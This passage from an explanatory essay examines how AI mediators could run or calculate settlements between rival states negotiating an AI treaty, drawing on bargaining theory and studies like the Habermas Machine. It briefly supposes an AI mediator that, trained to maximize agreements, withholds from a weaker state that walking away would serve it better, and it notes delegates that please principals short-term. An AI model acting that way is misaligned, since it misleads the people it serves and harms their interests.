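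Wagner recommends introducing a single text after the parties have explained their interests but before they commit to their own proposals, although it can also help to break a stalemate. The parties may start working on the details of a final text too early, and the mediator may find it hard to know how much to include. The mediator will also probably have to end with some kind of ultimatum, and a yes-or-no question makes refusing as simple as agreeing.

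### Why criticism costs less than a concession

A state that makes a concession tells its rival that it will take less than it said before. The rival can treat the new position as the starting point and ask for more, and the government's opponents at home can quote it. Criticizing the mediator's draft doesn't require a concession. State A can object that the inspection clause would leave most of State B's sites uninspected, and offer nothing in return. When the next draft gives A stronger inspections and B better terms on chips, it is the mediator who has proposed the trade, and A can still reject the entire text.

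Having the mediator write the text also helps. Negotiators tend to think less of an offer because the other side made it, a bias psychologists call reactive devaluation. They may read the same clause more calmly if it comes from a neutral party.

Criticizing drafts can still reveal a state's priorities. If A complains about inspections in every round and hardly mentions chips, B can work out A's priorities from how the drafts change. But A reveals them gradually and can stop if B does not seem to be negotiating seriously.

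### The single text applied to A and B

Suppose the mediator's first draft for A and B splits both issues in half, giving each state 50 points. A says the inspections are too weak, and B says the chip terms are too close to A's. Both would like better terms on the other issue too, so the mediator asks each state which change would matter more to it.

The second draft gives A three-quarters of the inspection issue and B three-quarters of the chip issue, which raises the payoffs to 60 for A and 55 for B. Both states prefer this draft but make the same complaints, so the mediator extends the trade. The third draft gives A all of the inspection issue and B all of the chip issue, for payoffs of 70 and 60. Any further change that helped one state would now hurt the other, and the mediator asks for a final answer.

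The mediator only had to learn which issue mattered more to each state and that both preferred each draft to the one before, without ever knowing that inspections were worth 70 points to A and 40 to B.

Moving in stages may also help each state deal with its own ministries. The final draft gives A nothing on chips, which some official in A's government is responsible for protecting. Raiffa describes experiments by Mayer (1988) in which a negotiator represented two principals, one concerned with money and the other with time. When told to balance their interests, the negotiator could not take advantage of differences with the other side. The solution was to let one principal do much better and compensate the other elsewhere. A government needs time to arrange such compensation, and a series of drafts gives it some warning.

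### Turning the text into an algorithm

A human mediator uses judgement to decide which revision would help both sides. *How to Select Fair Improving Directions in a Negotiation Model* (Ehtamo, Verkama and Hämäläinen, 1999) describes a procedure that replaces part of this judgement when there are two parties and the issues can vary continuously. The procedure produces efficient agreements under fairly general assumptions, even though the mediator never fully identifies either party's utility function and learns very little private information.

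The mediator starts from a draft and asks each party simple questions to work out which small changes it would like most. According to Ehtamo, Kettunen and Hämäläinen (2002), in *Method of Improving Directions*, a typical question is "Which one of these two alternatives do you prefer". The mediator then chooses a direction of change that would benefit both parties, and they move the draft in that direction for as long as both keep gaining. The mediator repeats the process from the new draft and stops when no direction is better for both.

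The choice of direction affects where the parties end up. Suppose the mediator starts from the even split and always moves midway between A's favorite direction and B's. A ends up with about 92% of the inspection issue and B with all of the chip issue, which is worth 64.1 points to A and 63.4 to B. The three drafts written by hand started from the same place and also improved both payoffs at every step, but they ended at 70 and 60. Both outcomes are efficient, so a mediator that promises only to help both sides at every step still has to choose a direction.

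Ehtamo, Kettunen and Hämäläinen (2001), in *Searching for Joint Gains in Multi-Party Negotiations*, extended the approach to several parties, as a coalition treaty would require. Ehtamo and Hämäläinen (2001), in *Interactive Multiple-Criteria Methods*, compared it with a second method, in which the mediator proposes a constraint on the agreement, such as a fixed rate of exchange between inspections and chips. Each state names the treaty it prefers at that rate, and the mediator adjusts the rate until they all name the same treaty. Ehtamo and Hämäläinen related both methods to the single negotiating text and suggested that software agents could use them to facilitate negotiations.

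These methods suit issues that the parties can adjust by degrees. Treaties also contain clauses that are either in or out, and the value of one may depend on another. For example, B might accept remote cameras only if the treaty bans sharing the footage. In 2003, Mark Klein and colleagues simulated negotiations over contracts with many such clauses. A mediator proposed random changes to the current draft, and two software agents voted on each change. If both accepted it, the mediator updated the draft.

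Agents that accepted only improvements often got stuck on mediocre contracts, because reaching a much better one would have meant passing through a worse one. Klein and colleagues therefore tried agents that sometimes accepted a loss, often at first and then less and less. When both agents did this, they came close to the best total payoff possible. But an agent that refused every loss did very well against one that accepted some, so each had a reason to refuse, even though two agents that refused did worse than two that accepted some losses. Klein and colleagues therefore let the agents mark their votes as strong or weak, and had the mediator keep count so that neither could keep getting its way at the other's expense.

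Rival states would have the same reason to be stubborn. A human mediator can make a temporary loss easier to accept by telling them that nothing is settled until everything is. An AI mediator could do the same and test many more drafts, but officials would not want to vote on thousands of them. They would need software to cast most of the votes, so the states would still have to describe their aims to a machine.

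### Alternating drafts

A mediator can leave the drafting to the states as well. With alternating drafts, one state proposes a full agreement, and the other either accepts it or replies with a full agreement of its own. They continue until one accepts or they give up. The mediator delivers the drafts, shows what has changed and enforces the rules. It should require complete drafts because a state that could propose one clause at a time might secure the clauses it liked and then stall on the rest.

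Drafting first and drafting last can both give a state an advantage. The first drafter chooses the structure and definitions that the other has to work with. If the states know which round is last, the last drafter can offer the other almost nothing, because the other must accept it or go without a treaty. The mediator can toss a coin for the first turn and avoid announcing a final round. Game theorists have shown that the parties' impatience also affects the result, so alternating turns is not enough to make the states equal.

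Each state should have the same time to reply, but two weeks is harder to meet for a ministry with 20 treaty lawyers than for one with 200. A limit that the smaller ministry can comfortably meet is fairer than a tight one. If the mediator translates drafts, answers technical questions or checks clauses for contradictions, it should do so for both sides, with the same model and the same limits on use. Even with equal help from the mediator, a state with better AI of its own will probably write better drafts.

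Some procedures make the states treat each other fairly by giving them matching roles. Wagner describes a proposal by Hopmann for cutting military forces in Europe, based on how children share a cake. Once the two alliances had roughly equal forces, each would spread up to 10,000 points over its own forces according to how much they contributed to its security. Every six months, each side would choose 400 points' worth of the other's forces to eliminate. A side that exaggerated the value of its tanks would have fewer points left for its aircraft, so its rival could eliminate more aircraft with the same 400 points.

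American and Soviet experts tried the method in a simulation run by research institutes in the two countries. At the end, both sides still had a defence in depth and could mobilize stored forces against a renewed threat. Wagner thought governments were unlikely to accept the method officially, but he thought it could give their negotiators new proposals. The method doesn't require a mediator to decide what a tank is worth, though the two sides still need a way to verify the cuts.

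### The Habermas Machine

In 2024 Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an AI relative of the single text in the journal *Science*. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people can reach agreement through reasoned discussion. It helped small groups in the United Kingdom write shared statements on divisive public questions. It worked like this:

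1. Each participant privately wrote an opinion on the question.
2. A language model used the opinions to write a set of candidate group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each participant would rank the candidates. A voting rule combined these predictions to select the statements that the group would see.
4. The participants ranked those statements themselves, and each wrote a criticism of the winner.
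5. The system wrote new candidates using the opinions and criticisms, and the group ranked again.

Across the experiments, which had 5,734 participants, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated the machine's as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average after the process. The revised statements kept the majority's view but took account of dissenters' criticisms. Results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the UK population.

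Like Fisher and Ury's architect, the Habermas Machine uses private interviews and repeated criticism. But the architect works on one draft, whereas the Habermas Machine writes many and predicts which the group will like. That prediction is a calculation about preferences, so the system is less purely procedural than it looks. Its way of combining rankings also works poorly with two parties. If A ranks one draft first and B ranks another first, neither draft has a majority and the vote is tied.

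The participants also had little to lose, since they were members of the public agreeing on a statement that bound nobody. A state would read a draft much more suspiciously if signing it meant opening its computing sites. The finding suggests that the loop of drafting and criticism can work with a machine as mediator, but it doesn't show that rival states would accept the resulting draft.

The system used a version of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model far weaker than the models of 2026. In 2025, Jarrett and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, published work on training language models to represent participants in this kind of process, for example by writing their criticisms for them. Mediator.ai, from 2026, also revises drafts, but it aims to compute a settlement. Both move some of the work from the parties to the machine. States that want a procedure because it leaves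 the decisions to them should be careful about letting a model criticize drafts on their behalf.

### Stopping short of the frontier

Even a careful procedure can end in a treaty that both states could improve on. In an experiment in Helsinki, Korhonen and colleagues had 20 pairs of students negotiate over wages, holidays, job security and fringe benefits. They gave each pair four drafts in turn, each better for both sides than the one before, and the fourth was efficient. The students could then accept the fourth draft or keep negotiating by themselves, and 17 pairs kept negotiating. Thirteen pairs settled on a different package, and nine of those packages could have been improved for both sides.

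Korhonen and colleagues treat nine out of 13 as statistically significant, but 13 tosses of a fair coin would give at least nine heads about 13% of the time. Still, nine pairs had an efficient draft and then agreed on an inefficient settlement. Real mediators would find it harder to provide such a draft. The experimenters could do it because they had assigned the students' points themselves. They also found that lopsided drafts usually led to lopsided settlements, so a mediator can influence the result without recommending one.

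In the *Negotiation Analysis Supplement*, Raiffa proposes a "post-settlement settlement". Once the parties have reached an agreement, they may invite a neutral joint analyst, skilled in both mediation and decision analysis, to look for another that both prefer. If the analyst finds none, the first agreement stands. The parties do not have to tell the analyst what they would get without a deal, because the first agreement replaces that outcome as the disagreement point.

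If A and B have agreed to split both issues in half, the analyst can look for treaties that give each of them more than 50 points. The efficient ones range from 75 points for A and 50 for B to 50 for A and 71.4 for B. The states risk little by looking and could gain a good deal.

The analyst still has to choose one of these treaties, and Raiffa concedes that the question of what is fair remains, but the choice now matters less. When the even split is the starting point, the Nash solution gives A 68.75 points and B about 60.7, and Kalai–Smorodinsky gives A 65 and B about 62.9. The choice of rule changes A's score by less than four points, compared with 6.4 when both states started from zero.

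Having an analyst improve an agreement after the states reach it works well for states that would otherwise miss possible gains. But if both know that the analyst will build on the first agreement, each has a reason to fight harder over it. Reopening a treaty may also alarm legislators who have just been persuaded to support it. Rival states would do better to call in the analyst after their negotiators have a complete text and before anyone signs.

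### Ratifying unequal power

A post-settlement settlement does not help a state that accepted a bad deal because it was weak. Luban discusses a well-known example in which Rich and Poor can have $1,000 if they agree on how to divide it. Rich offers Poor $100 and threatens to walk away. Rich can afford to lose the money and Poor can't, so Poor accepts. Their deal divides the whole $1,000, so an analyst can't improve it for Poor without taking money from Rich.

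If agreement is the test of success, this negotiation succeeded. It might even pass a test of equal satisfaction, because $100 could mean as much to Poor as $900 means to Rich. Luban thinks most people would still find the result outrageous, partly because Rich used economic bullying to get it. A believer in simple equality would want $500 each, and someone who wanted to distribute by need might give Poor $950.

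Calculation would do better here, though it would not give Poor half. If every dollar is worth the same to Rich, while Poor's satisfaction rises with the square root of Poor's share, the Nash solution gives Poor about $333 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution about $382. Rich and Poor both get nothing without a deal, so Rich's threat does not change either result. A procedure does not protect Poor in this way, because Rich can reject one draft after another until Poor gives in.

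Calculating a settlement loses much of this advantage when the stronger state really would be comfortable without an agreement, because the calculation starts from the status quo, which may be unfair, as Luban notes of Nash's solution. To correct that, the mediator would need a standard from outside the negotiation, which the stronger state has little reason to accept.

A mediator running a procedure can at least make sure the weaker state understands each draft, has time to consider it and knows it may refuse. The Model Standards acknowledge that a mediator cannot personally guarantee that every party's choice is free and informed. Luban points out that ending a negotiation without an agreement can sometimes be a success. If developers train an AI mediator to maximize the number of agreements, it will have little incentive to tell the weaker state that walking away might be better for it.

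## How far the two approaches differ, and how they can be joined

When a mediator only runs a fair procedure, the parties decide the result, but someone who knows the rules and what each party wants can often predict it. If taking turns at drafting always led two well-informed states to the Nash solution, they could let the mediator calculate it and reach the same result without talks.

### The Nash program

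In 1953, three years after publishing his axioms, Nash proposed testing a bargaining solution against a model of the negotiation. Economists call the research that grew out of this proposal the "Nash program". *The Nash Program* (Serrano, 2014) describes its purpose as bridging two branches of game theory. Cooperative theory, which includes Nash's axioms, selects a settlement from the feasible payoffs without describing how the parties negotiate, while noncooperative theory models their moves one by one.

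*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains how the test works. The theorist models a given kind of negotiation as a game by writing down the moves it allows. A bargaining solution suits that kind of negotiation if it is an equilibrium of the game, meaning that no party can gain if only it changes its strategy.

In Nash's own game, both parties name a demand at the same time. If some treaty can satisfy both demands, each party gets what it asked for, and otherwise there is no treaty. Every efficient treaty is an equilibrium, so the game does not single one out. If A demands 80 points and B demands 40, for example, neither can do better by changing only its own demand. The same reasoning supports a treaty worth 20 to A. Nash addressed this by making the parties slightly unsure which pairs of demands were feasible, so that each had to weigh a larger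 demand against a larger risk of getting nothing. As the uncertainty shrinks, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution.

### What alternating drafts lead to

Diplomats more often take turns proposing drafts than state their demands simultaneously. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a version of this turn-taking with no last round. A rejected offer binds nobody, and the parties have a reason to settle because delay leaves them worse off.

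Suppose each round of delay cuts the value of any treaty by 10% for both A and B. Rubinstein looked for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each party's strategy remains its best choice at every stage of the talks. This rules out bluffs. B can say it will never accept less than 80, but A ignores the threat if B would be better off accepting less when the offer came.

Let a₁ and b₁ be the payoffs to A and B from the treaty that A proposes when it is A's turn, and a₂ and b₂ the payoffs from the treaty that B proposes on its turn. A should offer B exactly what B could get by refusing. If B refuses, it gets b₂ a round later, which is worth only 0.9b₂ now. B reasons about A in the same way, so

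b₁ = 0.9b₂

a₂ = 0.9a₁

Neither state would waste value in its own draft, so both treaties lie on the efficient frontier. A's draft is on the steep stretch, where b₁ = 200 − 2a₁, and B's is on the gentler one, where b₂ = 100 − (4/7)a₂. Putting these together gives

200 − 2a₁ = 0.9 × (100 − (4/7) × 0.9a₁)

and a₁ comes to about 71.6. The other three payoffs follow from it. The same calculation with a 1% cost of delay gives a much smaller gap between the two drafts.

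| Cost of a round's delay | If A drafts first | If B drafts first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | A 71.6, B 56.9 | A 64.4, B 63.2 |
| 1% | A 70.1, B 59.7 | A 69.4, B 60.3 |

In each case the other state accepts the first draft. Drafting first gains A about seven points when delay does a lot of harm. The gain is less than one point when delay does little harm, and the payoffs are then close to the Nash solution of (70, 60).

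This result is not specific to the example. Because b₁ = 0.9b₂ and a₂ = 0.9a₁, the products a₁b₁ and a₂b₂ are equal. The two drafts therefore have the same Nash product, about 4,070 when delay reduces each state's gain by 10%, and they lie on either side of the treaty that maximizes it. As that loss shrinks, both drafts move closer to that treaty, even if neither state knows or cares about the Nash product.

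Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, studied one model in which parties want to settle because they are impatient and another in which they fear that the talks will break down. Each model has a single equilibrium of this kind, which approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible. For A and B, a 10% risk of collapse after every refusal gives the same figures as a 10% loss from delay, if a collapse leaves both with nothing.

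### Patience and the option of leaving

Equal turns do not cancel out unequal patience. When one party minds delay more than the other, the limit is a lopsided version of the Nash solution, which maximizes

u₁^(1/r₁) × u₂^(1/r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which delay erodes each party's payoff. If delay costs B three times as much as A, the treaty moves from (70, 60) to (75, 50). If it costs A three times as much as B, A gets only about 43.8 and B gets 75. Smaller differences have no effect here because the frontier bends sharply at (70, 60). The treaty stays there as long as B's rate is between two-thirds and seven-thirds of A's.

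Delay can matter far more when each party loses a fixed sum per round instead of a percentage. If two parties divide a dollar under this rule, the one that loses less per round takes the entire dollar if it proposes first, however small the difference. A government facing an election in the spring may lose more from delay than its rival, so it should worry about this before agreeing to a procedure because the turns are equal.

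The model also changes what a mediator should enter as the disagreement point. If A gets 50 points without a treaty, the Nash formula appears to give (75, 50). Under alternating drafts, the result depends on how A would get those 50 points. If A can collect them by walking out after it refuses an offer, the treaty remains (70, 60). A expects 70 by staying, so it won't walk out, and B can ignore the threat. If walking out were worth 80 to A, B would have to match that and would keep 40. The disagreement point moves only if A receives the 50 points when some outside event ends the talks, and the result is then (75, 50).

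A mediator that calculates the settlement therefore has to know what each state would have without a treaty, and whether the state could choose that alternative at any time or would only be left with it if talks failed. Under Nash's rule, this distinction makes a difference of five points to A and ten to B, compared with 6.4 and 3.6 when they disagreed about rules. Fairness may require a different disagreement point from the one that predicts behaviour, but then the states cannot defend the proposal as what fair talks would have produced.

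### Raiffa's midpoints

Raiffa worked on both approaches. Three decades before he wrote about the single negotiating text, he was working on rules that an arbitrator could apply, and his 1952 University of Michigan thesis is titled *Arbitration Schemes for Generalized Two-Person Games*. One of his rules from that period closely resembles a series of drafts.

*An Axiomatization of the Sequential Raiffa Solution* (Trockel 2009) sets out the procedure. It starts from no treaty and identifies the best treaty for A that leaves B no worse off, and the best treaty for B that leaves A no worse off. It then moves to the midpoint between them and repeats from there until no further improvement is possible.

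| Step | Best for A | Best for B | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 100, B 0 | A 0, B 100 | A 50, B 50 |
| 2 | A 75, B 50 | A 50, B 71.4 | A 62.5, B 60.7 |
| 3 | A 68.75, B 60.7 | A 62.5, B 64.3 | A 65.6, B 62.5 |

The last midpoint is on the frontier, between the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the Nash solution. A mediator could announce Raiffa's rule, calculate (65.6, 62.5) and propose it. Or it could show the states three successive drafts, asking each time what they would most like to improve, and reach the same treaty. *Axiomatic Characterizations of the Raiffa and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions* finds the rule especially appealing as a model of how negotiations proceed when both parties can gain.

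Trockel thinks the rule also avoids adding another principle of fairness, because it just reapplies the axioms that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions share: efficiency, scale invariance and symmetry. When the frontier is a straight line, these three alone select the midpoint of the part that leaves neither party worse off. Raiffa's first step treats the line from (100, 0) to (0, 100) as if it were the frontier, and each later step does the same with what remains.

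This does not end the argument between A and B about rules because, as Trockel's analysis shows, the Nash solution also comes from applying the three axioms to a straight line. But Nash's line lies outside the feasible set and touches it at the line's midpoint. For A and B, it runs from (140, 0) to (0, 120) and touches the set at (70, 60). The states would still have to choose between drawing lines inside the set and drawing one outside it, and that choice is worth more than four points to A.

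A timetable can remove the need for them to choose. Suppose a coin toss decides who drafts in each round, delay harms neither state, and the talks have a fixed last round. In the last round, the drafter can take everything, so the average outcome before the toss is (50, 50). In the round before, whoever drafts has to offer the other side 50 points, so the outcome is (75, 50) or (50, 71.4), with an average of (62.5, 60.7). These two averages are Raiffa's midpoints.

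*A characterization of a limit solution for finite horizon bargaining problems* (Imai and Salonen, 2012) adds impatience to this game and makes the rounds very short. The outcome is near Raiffa's solution when the deadline is close, and moves to Nash's as the deadline gets further away. A would prefer a distant deadline and B a close one. A mediator that only sets the deadline is therefore choosing between two fairness rules, even if nobody involved thinks of it that way.

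### Turning a rule into a game

Theorists have also worked in the opposite direction, designing a game whose equilibrium is the settlement that a given rule selects. This is called implementation. The states then never have to submit their preferences to a machine that applies the rule, because they reach the same settlement by playing the game in their own interests.

Moulin (1984), in *Implementing the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution*, did this with an auction. Each party bids a probability, and the higher bidder proposes a treaty. The other party can accept it or demand a treaty of its own choosing. If the higher bidder agrees to that demand, a referee holds a lottery in which the demanded treaty takes effect with the probability the higher bidder named. If the higher bidder refuses, or the lottery goes against the treaty, there is no treaty.

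Suppose A wins with a bid of 70%. If B insists on its ideal treaty, it has a 70% chance of getting it. That chance is worth 70 points to B, so A has to offer B at least 70. A state that wins the right to propose with a higher bid therefore has to offer the other state more. At low bids, each state would rather win than lose, so they bid each other up. At about 63.6%, winning and losing are equally good, because both states get 63.6 points either way. This is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which the states reach without anyone calculating it. In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues doubt whether this "auctioning of fractions of a dictatorship" counts as bargaining in the ordinary sense.

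Peitler designed a game for the relative utilitarian solution. Every party proposes a treaty and states how good it would be for each party, as a fraction of that party's best possible result. If they all propose the same treaty, it takes effect. If they disagree, they take turns accepting or rejecting the proposal with the highest total of claimed benefits. A party that rejects it receives the benefit that the proposal claimed for it, and everyone else gets what they would have had without a deal. Exaggerated claims therefore lead somebody to reject the treaty. A and B would both propose (70, 60), with claims of 0.7 and 0.6. Some problems have several relative utilitarian settlements, and Peitler proves that no game can always have exactly these settlements as its equilibrium outcomes. But the equilibria of this game lead only to such settlements, and they include every one that gives all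 parties more than they would get without a deal.

Serrano (1996), in *A comment on the Nash program and the theory of implementation*, showed that these games must rely on refined versions of equilibrium to implement most cooperative solutions. Each party must respond well to what the other actually does, and both must also agree about what would happen after moves that neither makes.

### What the theory assumes about the states

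In Rubinstein's model, the players agree on the first offer because each knows the other's payoffs and how much the other loses by waiting, and so can work out what the other will accept and offer exactly that. States that bargained this way would hardly need a mediator. When real talks last three years, some of these assumptions must be wrong.

The models' most obviously wrong assumption is that the states know each other's preferences. Most governments could not write down even their own. The models also treat a state as a single player, whereas Raiffa's negotiators answered to committees. Finally, they assume that no one can make a binding threat, but states sometimes can. For example, a legislature can pass a resolution against foreign inspectors that prevents its negotiators from accepting them. If two states both do this, they are back in Nash's simultaneous game, where almost any outcome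 is possible.

The equivalence also weakens when more parties join. With three players taking turns to divide a cake, any division can be an equilibrium if a round of delay reduces the cake's value by no more than half. A coalition treaty on AI would have many more than three members. A more practical problem is that the threats in Moulin's game depend on a lottery. If a state insisted on its own treaty, there would be a 36% chance that the lottery left both sides with nothing. They would surely then reopen the talks, so the lottery would not deter either side.

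Even where the prediction is correct, it doesn't show that the result is fair. Binmore and colleagues say in their survey that the theory has only peripheral relevance to questions such as what a just agreement is or how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute. They use the Nash solution to forecast what rational bargainers will do, given their patience and power. The state that gets 43.8 points because it needed an agreement quickly might accept the forecast and still object to the treaty.

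### When each state hides its strength

When states have secrets, a mediator can help them in a way that neither a formula nor a timetable does. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies two states that may go to war over something they both want. Each knows whether it is strong or weak, but not whether its rival is. The paper examines how much a mediator loses, compared with an arbitrator, by being unable to enforce its proposals.

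A numerical example shows how their result works. The prize is worth 100 points, and a war would destroy a fifth of it. Each state has a 40% chance of being strong. Two equally matched states can each expect 40 points from a war, while a strong state fighting a weak one can expect 60 and the weak one 20. The mediator cannot just propose an equal division, because a strong state expects 52 points from fighting a rival of unknown strength and would refuse 50.

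An arbitrator does best by hearing each state in private and awarding 57.5 points to a strong state that faces a weak one. Once it learns that its rival is weak, the strong state would rather fight for 60, but the award binds it. A mediator cannot bind the states, so if it proposes 57.5, the strong state works out that its rival is weak and goes to war.

The mediator can get the same average by varying its proposals. When one state is strong and the other weak, it proposes 60–40 three times in four and 50–50 the rest of the time, which averages 57.5 for the strong state. When both are strong, it sometimes proposes 50–50 as well, so a strong state that receives an equal offer cannot tell whether its rival is strong or weak. With these numbers, the two cases are equally likely. Fighting would then give the state either 60 or 40, an average of 50, so it does just as well by accepting.

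This works only if the mediator withholds what it knows. If it told the strong state the truth about its rival, the equal offer would fail every time. Withholding also encourages honesty in the private meetings, because a weak state can admit its weakness without being sure that the other side will find out and exploit it.

The mediator must also make it risky to claim strength, or weak states would claim it too. So when both states say they are strong, the mediator proposes an equal division only three times in eight and otherwise abandons the talks, which in this model means war. The overall chance of war is 10%, the same as with the arbitrator. If the states tell each other their strength directly, a strong state always insists on 60 from a weak one, so a weak state gains more by bluffing. The talks must then collapse more often to deter bluffing, and the best arrangement that keeps the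 states honest leaves a 13% chance of war.

Hörner and colleagues proved that a mediator does as well as an arbitrator throughout their model. This result depends on the mediator being willing to quit. They argue that if a mediator cannot commit to quitting, mediation may be no more effective than direct talks. Human mediators would find it extremely hard to walk away from a possible peace because a random draw required it. Software could easily follow the rule, but a state whose talks had just collapsed might well suspect that the draw was rigged. A mediator that has to keep secrets is also hard to audit.

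Whether private meetings help also depends on what the states are hiding. Fey and Ramsay found no advantage in such meetings when states hide how much a war would harm them. In Hörner and colleagues' model, the advantage comes from secrets about who would win. In talks about AI, a state's aversion to inspections is probably closer to the secrets Fey and Ramsay studied, while the size of its laboratories' lead is closer to those in Hörner and colleagues' model.

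Mediation can also affect what states do before a dispute starts. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) models states that decide in secret whether to arm. Direct peace talks made war less likely for any given level of arms, but this made arming less dangerous, so more states armed and the total risk of war could rise. A confidential mediator of the kind described above avoided this problem because its proposals minimize the reward for falsely claiming strength, which also reduces the reward for arming.

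This mediator does not fit easily into either approach. Meirowitz and colleagues place it close to what one scholar of mediation calls "procedural mediation", because the parties let it set the process and steer the talks. But it also calculates every proposal it makes, based on what the states will accept rather than what is fair, which is why its proposals include a bonus for strength.

The mathematics behind both papers includes the revelation principle, which goes back to the economist Roger Myerson. Under this principle, a mediator could reproduce the outcome of any equilibrium of any procedure by asking each party privately for its information and then recommending what to do, and no party would have a reason to lie or disobey. In theory, then, a calculating mediator can do whatever a procedural one can. But to copy a procedure, the mediator has to know how the parties would have acted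 under it, and the parties have to tell the mediator what they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

### Calculating after the talks, or before them

A designer can use calculation for some parts of a negotiation and leave others to the states. Software is good at finding treaties that both states would prefer to the current proposal, but it is much less suited to deciding which of those treaties the states ought to want. Several designs divide the work this way, differing mainly in when the calculation takes place.

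In Raiffa's post-settlement settlement, the computation comes last, when an analyst improves on an agreement the states have already reached. The drawback is that each state has a reason to fight harder over that first agreement. In the example, if the first agreement splits both issues evenly and gives each state 50 points, the Nash solution gives A 68.75 and B 60.7. If B had pushed the first agreement to 45 for A and 55 for B, the Nash solution would give A 61.9 and B 64.6. A would lose almost seven points in the final treaty because it gave up five in the first agreement.

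The result about walking out suggests a remedy. The analyst could calculate from what the states would have had with no treaty, and use the first agreement only as a minimum that neither may fall below. Both (50, 50) and (45, 55) would then lead to (70, 60), which gives each state more than either agreement did. Gaining a few extra points in the first round would matter to a state only if its first-round score already exceeded what the rule would give it. However, the states would have to agree on a rule and on what having no treaty would mean for them. Raiffa's version doesn't require this.

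The mediator can also calculate first, working out a settlement and offering it as the opening draft of a single text, which the states may criticize like any other draft. Negotiators in Europe's acid rain talks used computed scenarios in a similar, non-binding way. Because the draft can be changed, the mediator can prepare it from rough guesses about what the states want. Suppose it believes that A divides its points 60 to 40 between inspections and chips, and B 45 to 55, when the true figures are 70 to 30 and 40 to 60. Nash's rule still gives A all of the inspection issue and B all of the chip issue. Adjusted winner would have A hand back about a twenty-first of the inspection issue, instead of the eleventh it would hand back under the true figures. The states can easily correct mistakes of that size by objecting to the draft, and neither has had to reveal its full priorities.

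The states would not have to agree on a rule beforehand. The mediator could calculate drafts under two or three reputable rules, show that they differ only over a small share of the inspections, and leave the states to negotiate that share. This seems the most promising use of calculation between rivals, since it moves them away from (50, 50) quickly without asking either to accept the other's idea of fairness. But a computed draft carries authority, and Korhonen and colleagues' students in Helsinki tended to stay near whatever drafts they received.

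### Delegates and a neutral system

Forethought's sketch of automated negotiation mixes calculation and procedure throughout. Each party has an AI delegate that works for it alone. The delegate reads the background documents, asks its principal about the points it is least sure of, models what the principal wants, and plans how to negotiate. If something important comes up that it cannot judge confidently, it asks the principal again. It finally returns with a proposal and an explanation of why a better deal would be hard to get.

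The delegates communicate through a neutral mediation system. A trusted third party might run it, or, when the stakes are higher, it might use transparent code with cryptographic protection. The system receives private information from each side without passing it on, searches for deals that every party would view favorably, and proposes them to the delegates. Developers would train it to help the parties reach outcomes that are fair and that the parties want.

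When software tests thousands of small revisions to a single text, no official would vote on them all. In this design a delegate could, and it could refer the few that mattered to a minister. The design also gives each state some protection against the mediator. A state that doubts the neutral system will want its own software to check each proposal, with the power to reject it. If the revelation principle were the only consideration, the delegates would be unnecessary, because the states could truthfully disclose their private information to the neutral system.

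The parties would still have reasons to lie. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a sale would benefit both, no voluntary and unsubsidized procedure can ensure that every worthwhile sale goes ahead. That limit applies to both haggling and calculation. Forethought hopes for a system in which lying seldom helps, helps only a little, or helps only in circumstances that a party would struggle to recognize. The last of these protections is weaker if each party has a capable delegate looking for those circumstances.

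Forethought does not claim that states could use this yet. It thinks the security that high-stakes negotiation requires is out of reach for now, and that making a delegate serve its principal's real interests, instead of pleasing the principal in the short term, is still an unsolved problem. It suggests starting with matters such as office temperature. A foreign ministry also has to worry that a delegate that knows its government's true priorities would be a very attractive target for the other side's spies.

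Delegates would resemble the players of game theory more closely than diplomats do. They could work through Rubinstein's equations and exchange drafts in seconds, so another round would add almost no delay, which is the condition under which alternating drafts lead to the Nash solution. But the prediction also requires terms that the parties can adjust finely. Binmore and colleagues give the example of a dollar that two equally patient players can divide only into whole cents. If a round of delay costs them less than 1% of its value, any division can be an equilibrium. Treaty clauses are much coarser than cents, so two very fast delegates arguing over whether inspectors may enter a building could find that many different treaties were stable. The procedure would not select one, and they would need a rule or a decision from the people they represent.

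## Whether an AI running a neutral procedure can still tilt the result

When the states could live with many different treaties, small choices by the mediator may decide which one they sign. Suppose the mediator starts states A and B at an even split, worth 50 points to each, and may only make edits that leave neither worse off. The talks can then end anywhere on the efficient frontier from 75 points for A and 50 for B to 50 for A and 71.4 for B, so the choice of edits alone can move A's payoff by up to 25 points.

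Every edit that benefits both states gives A more of the inspection issue and B more of the chip issue, but the mediator sets the rate of exchange. If A gives up 7% of the chip issue for each 10% of the inspection issue it gains, A finishes with 74.5 points and B with 51. If A gives up 20% instead, A finishes with 52.5 and B with 70. Both states gain at every step under either rate. A's score differs by 22 points between the two rates, more than three times the 6.4 points that separated the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

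Steering is a mediator's influence, intended or not, on which settlement the states reach. To favour A on purpose, the mediator would need to know roughly what B would accept. Even a mediator with no favourite has to pick a rate at which the states trade concessions. Swapping equal percentages looks neutral and leads to (70, 60), but that result depends on how the treaty measures each issue, since 10% of the sites may not hold 10% of the computing power.

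B can see that it is getting 7% for 10%, and it can hold out for more. But only the mediator has heard from both sides, so B doesn't know whether A would accept less. B therefore cannot easily tell whether an edit is the best one available or gives it less than it could get.

### Other ways to steer

The first draft also affects the result. If it gave A 60% of each issue, A would start with 60 points and B with 40, and the possible endpoints would run from (80, 40) to (60, 65.7). The order of issues matters if the mediator finalizes each one before starting the next. Once the states have finalized their split of the inspection issue, B has nothing left to offer A in return for chips, and they may well stay at (50, 50).

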